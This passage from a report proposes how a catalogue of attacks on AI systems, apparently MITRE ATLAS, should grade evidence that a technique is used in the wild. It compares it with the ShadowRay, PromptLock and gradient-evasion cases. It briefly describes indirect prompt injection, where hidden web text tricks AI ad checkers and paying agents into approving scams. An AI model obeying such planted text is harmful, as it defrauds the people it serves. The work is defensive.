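|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A report rated C2 makes a claim that is probably true and comes from a fairly reliable source. The letter depends on the source's record, so a new source gets an F. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) notes that an F doesn't necessarily mean the source is untrustworthy. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) says the doctrine also advises analysts to separate facts from interpretations.

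Rating the source and the claim separately would have helped with the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. The paper, co-written by MIT researchers, might well get a B as a source, but the claim would get a 4 or 5 because of how the paper counted attacks. Conversely, a stranger who reports a malicious package would get an F as a source, but other people can open the file and confirm the claim, which would make the report F1.

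People struggle to keep the two ratings separate. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) reports a test of 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course. In one task, the captains saw one of a report's two ratings and estimated how likely each value of the other was. Ten treated the ratings as independent, as the Army's manual instructed. The other 27 expected the ratings to match, so that a source rated A would most often come with a claim rated 1. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they couldn't truly make the two judgements independently.

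Samet also describes an Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in the 1960s. Of the reports that carried ratings, 87% had a letter and number at the same level, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were rated B2. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources are right more often. But readers learn little from a scale with 36 combinations if most reports get the same one.

The captains also interpreted the same words very differently. For example, they put the chance that a "possibly true" report was true anywhere from 40% to 80%. They agreed much more when ranking 25 combinations of ratings by how much belief each deserved, and the correlation between pairs of captains averaged 0.89. The claim's rating mattered more to them than the source's. On average, they gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source a 75% chance of being true, and an improbable report from a completely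 reliable source only 38%.

Samet suggested replacing both ratings with a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, and 21 of the captains favoured a single scale. This is a serious argument against separate fields, but the evidence is old and comes from people who saw bare codes with no report to read, so it is a rough guide to how curators of AI attacks would behave.

A catalogue can avoid part of the problem by asking about facts: whether the source could see the attack for itself, whether it published evidence that others can examine, and whether anyone independent has confirmed it. It can also adopt Samet's number by publishing each curator's estimate of the probability that a threat actor has used the technique. Readers could then apply their own thresholds, such as the hospital's 10% and the insurer's 50%, which a label alone doesn't allow. There is no direct evidence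 that curators would answer the factual questions more consistently than the captains used the code.

### MITRE's confidence scores

"Confidence" means something else in MITRE's 2026 work on ambiguous techniques, which look much the same in computer records whether an attacker or an ordinary employee uses them. For example, an administrator and an intruder may both run a script. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) describes a method for scoring the logs that could help a defender tell attackers from employees.

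The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques Overview* uses six metrics to assess telemetry, the data that systems record about their own activity, and calls the result "Telemetry Confidence". Three of the metrics describe the log itself. Fidelity is how rich and precise the log is, noise is how much data it produces, and timeliness is how soon that data arrives. The other three depend on the technique. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to evade detection, coverage is how many versions of the technique the log can reveal, and context is how much the log shows about intent.

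A high score means a log would help detect an attack, not that an attack has happened. A record of every web request the invented email assistant made might score well even if nobody ever attacked it. If a catalogue used these scores as evidence grades, the techniques that are easiest to monitor would look like the ones attackers use most.

The scores could still help curators interpret a lack of reports. If defenders searched logs with good coverage, they would probably have noticed an attack, so *d* in the earlier formula is high. If the logs reveal only one version of the technique, *d* is low and "none found" is weak evidence. The entry should therefore name the logs that defenders searched.

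Cunningham and Feffer also keep cost out of the confidence score because costs differ from team to team. Evidence grades should likewise leave out a technique's danger, because the harm it could do depends on who is using the system. Seven organisations, including Microsoft and Lloyds Banking Group, helped validate the scoring, but Cunningham and Feffer don't report how often different people gave the same log the same score.

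### What should earn the label "Realized"?

The rules for the headline label are this proposal's own, though several follow CISA. A technique should become Realized when at least one case meets all four conditions:

1. Someone used the technique against a live target, or against a decoy that looked like one.
2. The target's owner had not agreed to it.
3. The person was not a good-faith researcher who reported the result.
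4. The evidence identifies a particular event, file or page and passes the test for sources described below.

Failed attempts count as realized, but the headline gives the furthest outcome that the evidence supports: "Realized: attempt", "Realized: success" or "Realized: harm". Scans, proofs of concept and tools for sale don't count. Text on a web page counts only if its content shows a purpose that the AI's owner would reject, such as getting the AI to approve a scam. A prompt asking for a poem about corn doesn't count.

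If no case qualifies, a technique shown to work on a live product or a realistic system is Demonstrated, and one shown to work only in a laboratory is Feasible. A technique that nobody has shown to work is Theoretical, a label that ATLAS lacks.

These rules settle several of the disputed ATLAS cases. The Amazon Q attack would count as an attempt, and the sale of ProKYC wouldn't count. Neither of the researchers' break-ins, at Clearview AI and at the exposed OpenClaw panels, would make a technique Realized. Businesses that plant favourable memories in people's assistants would count, because the users agreed only to a summary.

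One company's report should be enough if it describes an attack on the company's own product or systems, just as CISA accepts a vendor's own advisory. It should also be enough if it includes the evidence an outsider would need to reach the same conclusion, such as a copy of the malicious file. Either way, the report supports only what the company could observe. Anthropic's 2025 espionage report would therefore support "Realized: success" for the deception of Claude, but not the claim that the operators worked for the Chinese state.

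The knowledge base should mark other claims from a single company as "reported by one source" and leave the headline label unchanged until an independent source confirms them. News articles and catalogue entries that repeat the same report don't count as confirmation. This rule will sometimes delay a correct label, but a hospital willing to act on weaker evidence can use the "reported by one source" note without waiting.

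### Disputes, downgrades and expiry

A dispute should appear beside the headline with the objector's name, the date and the exact claim disputed. A catalogue's filters should never hide disputed entries. Many scanners hid the Ray flaw in this way. Curators should answer each objection by a fixed deadline, perhaps 30 days, and publish their reasons. The headline should stay the same until they have done both.

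A Realized label records that an attack happened, so it shouldn't lapse with time. Curators should lower it only if they withdraw or reclassify the last remaining case that supports it. They should also keep readers from mistaking an old attack for a current one. After two years without a new sighting, they could add the year of the last one to the headline. The headline for poisoning a chatbot through its conversations, as users did with Tay, would then read "Realized: success, last seen 2016".

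The choice of two years is a judgement, but a much shorter period would be risky. The zero-day study showed that attacks can go unnoticed for most of a year, so a year without reported attacks is poor evidence that attackers have stopped. Curators should also review every entry once a year and mark it "review overdue" if they miss the date.

Test results can become outdated too. EchoLeak should remain in the record as proof that an attack worked on a live product, along with the date of Microsoft's fix.

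### Four cases

The table applies the scheme to four cases. The one-word grades for planted web instructions (which fall under indirect prompt injection) and gradient-based evasion come from ATLAS's July 2026 file. The other two grades follow from ATLAS's definitions.

| | Planted web instructions | ShadowRay | PromptLock | Gradient-based evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word grade | Demonstrated | Realized | Feasible | Demonstrated |
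| Most realistic setting where it worked | Live product, in a test | Customers' clusters, according to Oligo | Laboratory | Commercial malware detector, in a test |
| Actor in the wild | Unidentified fraudsters | Unidentified; some mined cryptocurrency | None known; university researchers built it | None known |
| Outcome in the wild | Attempt; success unknown | Attempt; one company reports success and harm | None found | Unknown |
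| Source and corroboration | Unit 42 and Zscaler found separate campaigns | Oligo's report; Shadowserver's honeypots confirm attempts | The researchers' own paper; ESET found the program independently | Research papers; one study of a phishing detector's data couldn't settle the question |
| First and last sighting | First unknown; Unit 42 reported a case in March 2026; last unknown | September 2023; December 2025 | None in the wild | None known |
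| Variant and system | Hidden text aimed at AI ad checkers and AI agents that can pay; no affected product confirmed | Ray clusters open to the internet without a password | Prototype ransomware that used an OpenAI model; an attack with AI | Changes to a file or image calculated from a model's gradient |
| Frequency | Unknown; 285 of 24.8 million hosts carried planted instructions, many of them not attacks | Unknown; no total for exposed clusters | No known attacks | Unknown |
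| Headline | Realized: attempt | Realized: attempt; success reported by one source | Feasible; not an attack on AI | Demonstrated; use unknown |

Instructions planted in web pages move up a grade, but the headline is more modest than "Realized" alone would be. From it, a company with an AI agent that can spend money learns that fraudsters are trying to trick such agents, and an insurer learns that there is no confirmed loss to price.

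The ShadowRay headline is probably too cautious. Oligo described hijacked clusters in detail, and the attack needed no password, so some attempts very likely worked. But Oligo was reporting on other companies' clusters, and the honeypots can confirm only attempts. A victim's statement would be enough to change the headline to "Realized: success". Ray operators should close the open interface now, whichever headline is right.

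PromptLock shows how the fields would limit the damage from an early mistake. On the day of ESET's announcement, curators would have recorded the actor as "unknown" and the outcome as "none found", because ESET had seen no attacks. They therefore couldn't have classified the program as Realized. When the university came forward two days later, curators would have changed the actor and the setting without having to retract a claim that a crime had occurred.

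The scheme also distinguishes PromptLock from gradient-based evasion, while a filter for Realized techniques would hide both. PromptLock's origin is known, and it has no known victim. Gradient-based evasion is hard to recognise, so the lack of a recorded attack is weak evidence that none has happened. A bank could reasonably ignore PromptLock itself and still test its fraud detector against gradient attacks.

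### The cost in labour

People often leave optional fields empty, as Krawczyk and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database. In the Army exercise that Samet describes, fewer than half of the reports included both ratings. Early readers of the taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues called it bureaucratic and said it required information a reporter wouldn't have.

ATLAS has an advantage because the fields would be attached to its case studies, and it had only 68 of them in July 2026. If each case study took two hours, one person could fill in the fields for all of them in 17 working days. ATLAS gained 35 case studies in the preceding ten months, and at that rate new ones would take about seven hours a month. MITRE could require the actor, outcome, source and dates and leave the other fields optional. Curators could answer "unknown", though they might overuse it to save time.

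The two-hour estimate is a guess that only a trial could check. Bieringer and colleagues also consider the choice of compulsory fields an open question.

### The effect on agreement

With more fields, two curators have more chances to disagree. If they agreed 90% of the time on each of seven fields, their whole records would match in only about 48% of cases, by the same calculation as for the three judgements behind a grade. The headline should match more often because it depends on fewer fields. Separate fields also let an editor see where two curators disagree, for example only about permission.

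There is little direct evidence. Three of the researchers who developed Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy used it to tag five incidents. Their average agreement, measured as the tags coders shared divided by all the tags they used, was 0.71. Agreement was lowest on harm, where two of the three had much less background than the third. The coders also had trouble judging whether an incident could happen to other AI systems. When ChatGPT tagged incidents, its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, so an AI could draft entries but people would have to check them.

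Clear rules may also help less than expected. Samet reports a study by Baker and Mace in which officers on an intelligence course rated reports with known correct answers. Their ratings of the claims' accuracy differed from the correct answer about half the time, and a flow diagram that led them through the decision with simple questions made no difference. The revised rulebook for AI service failures is more encouraging, but it covered an easier task.

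There is therefore no good evidence yet that this scheme would improve agreement. The trial proposed earlier for ATLAS grades could test this by giving some raters the separate fields and others a single label. *Study survey*, an online questionnaire, may also help. It asks security professionals to match observations to ATT&CK techniques and includes a part titled "How Much Detail is Enough?"

### Victims who want to stay anonymous

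A bank may be willing to help other banks but not to announce that criminals hijacked its email assistant. Bieringer and colleagues allow reporters to use a pseudonym or remain anonymous. The schema by Agarwal and Nene hides the submitter's name, email address and the news sources they relied on, but publishes a link to a description of the incident. A catalogue of attacks should always publish its public sources, because readers need them to check the grade.

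If a bank reported an attack privately, two curators could examine its evidence and publish the description "financial company, private report, evidence examined". The case could support Realized because the bank would be describing an attack on its own system. ATT&CK's separate category for techniques known only from non-public reports is a precedent. Curators would also have to blur some details, such as by giving the quarter instead of the day, because a product version and an exact date might identify the victim.

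If a knowledge base accepted private reports, outsiders would have to trust its curators, and a false report would be hard to expose. HiddenLayer's survey suggests that anonymity would reassure some victims, but not that they would report attacks.

### Help for attackers

Criminals could use a field that records success to choose which methods to copy, and they could use the system field to find a vulnerable product. This is a real risk because adversaries are known to adopt published techniques.

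A description such as "Hidden text told an ad checker that the page had already passed review" is enough for grading, so the scheme doesn't require the text of the attack. If a product has an unfixed flaw, curators can withhold the product's name and version until the vendor fixes it, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak. They should set a time limit, because attackers may already know about the flaw and customers can't protect themselves from something they haven't heard of.

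Delay makes less sense for a whole technique, which no vendor can patch. Cunningham and Dotter describe code that imitates prompt injection attacks on organisations' chatbots, which MITRE already plans to release so that defenders can test their own systems. A date and an outcome would give an attacker little help beyond what working attack code provides. This comparison is untested, and showing how much catalogue entries help attackers or defenders would require data on attacks before and after publication.
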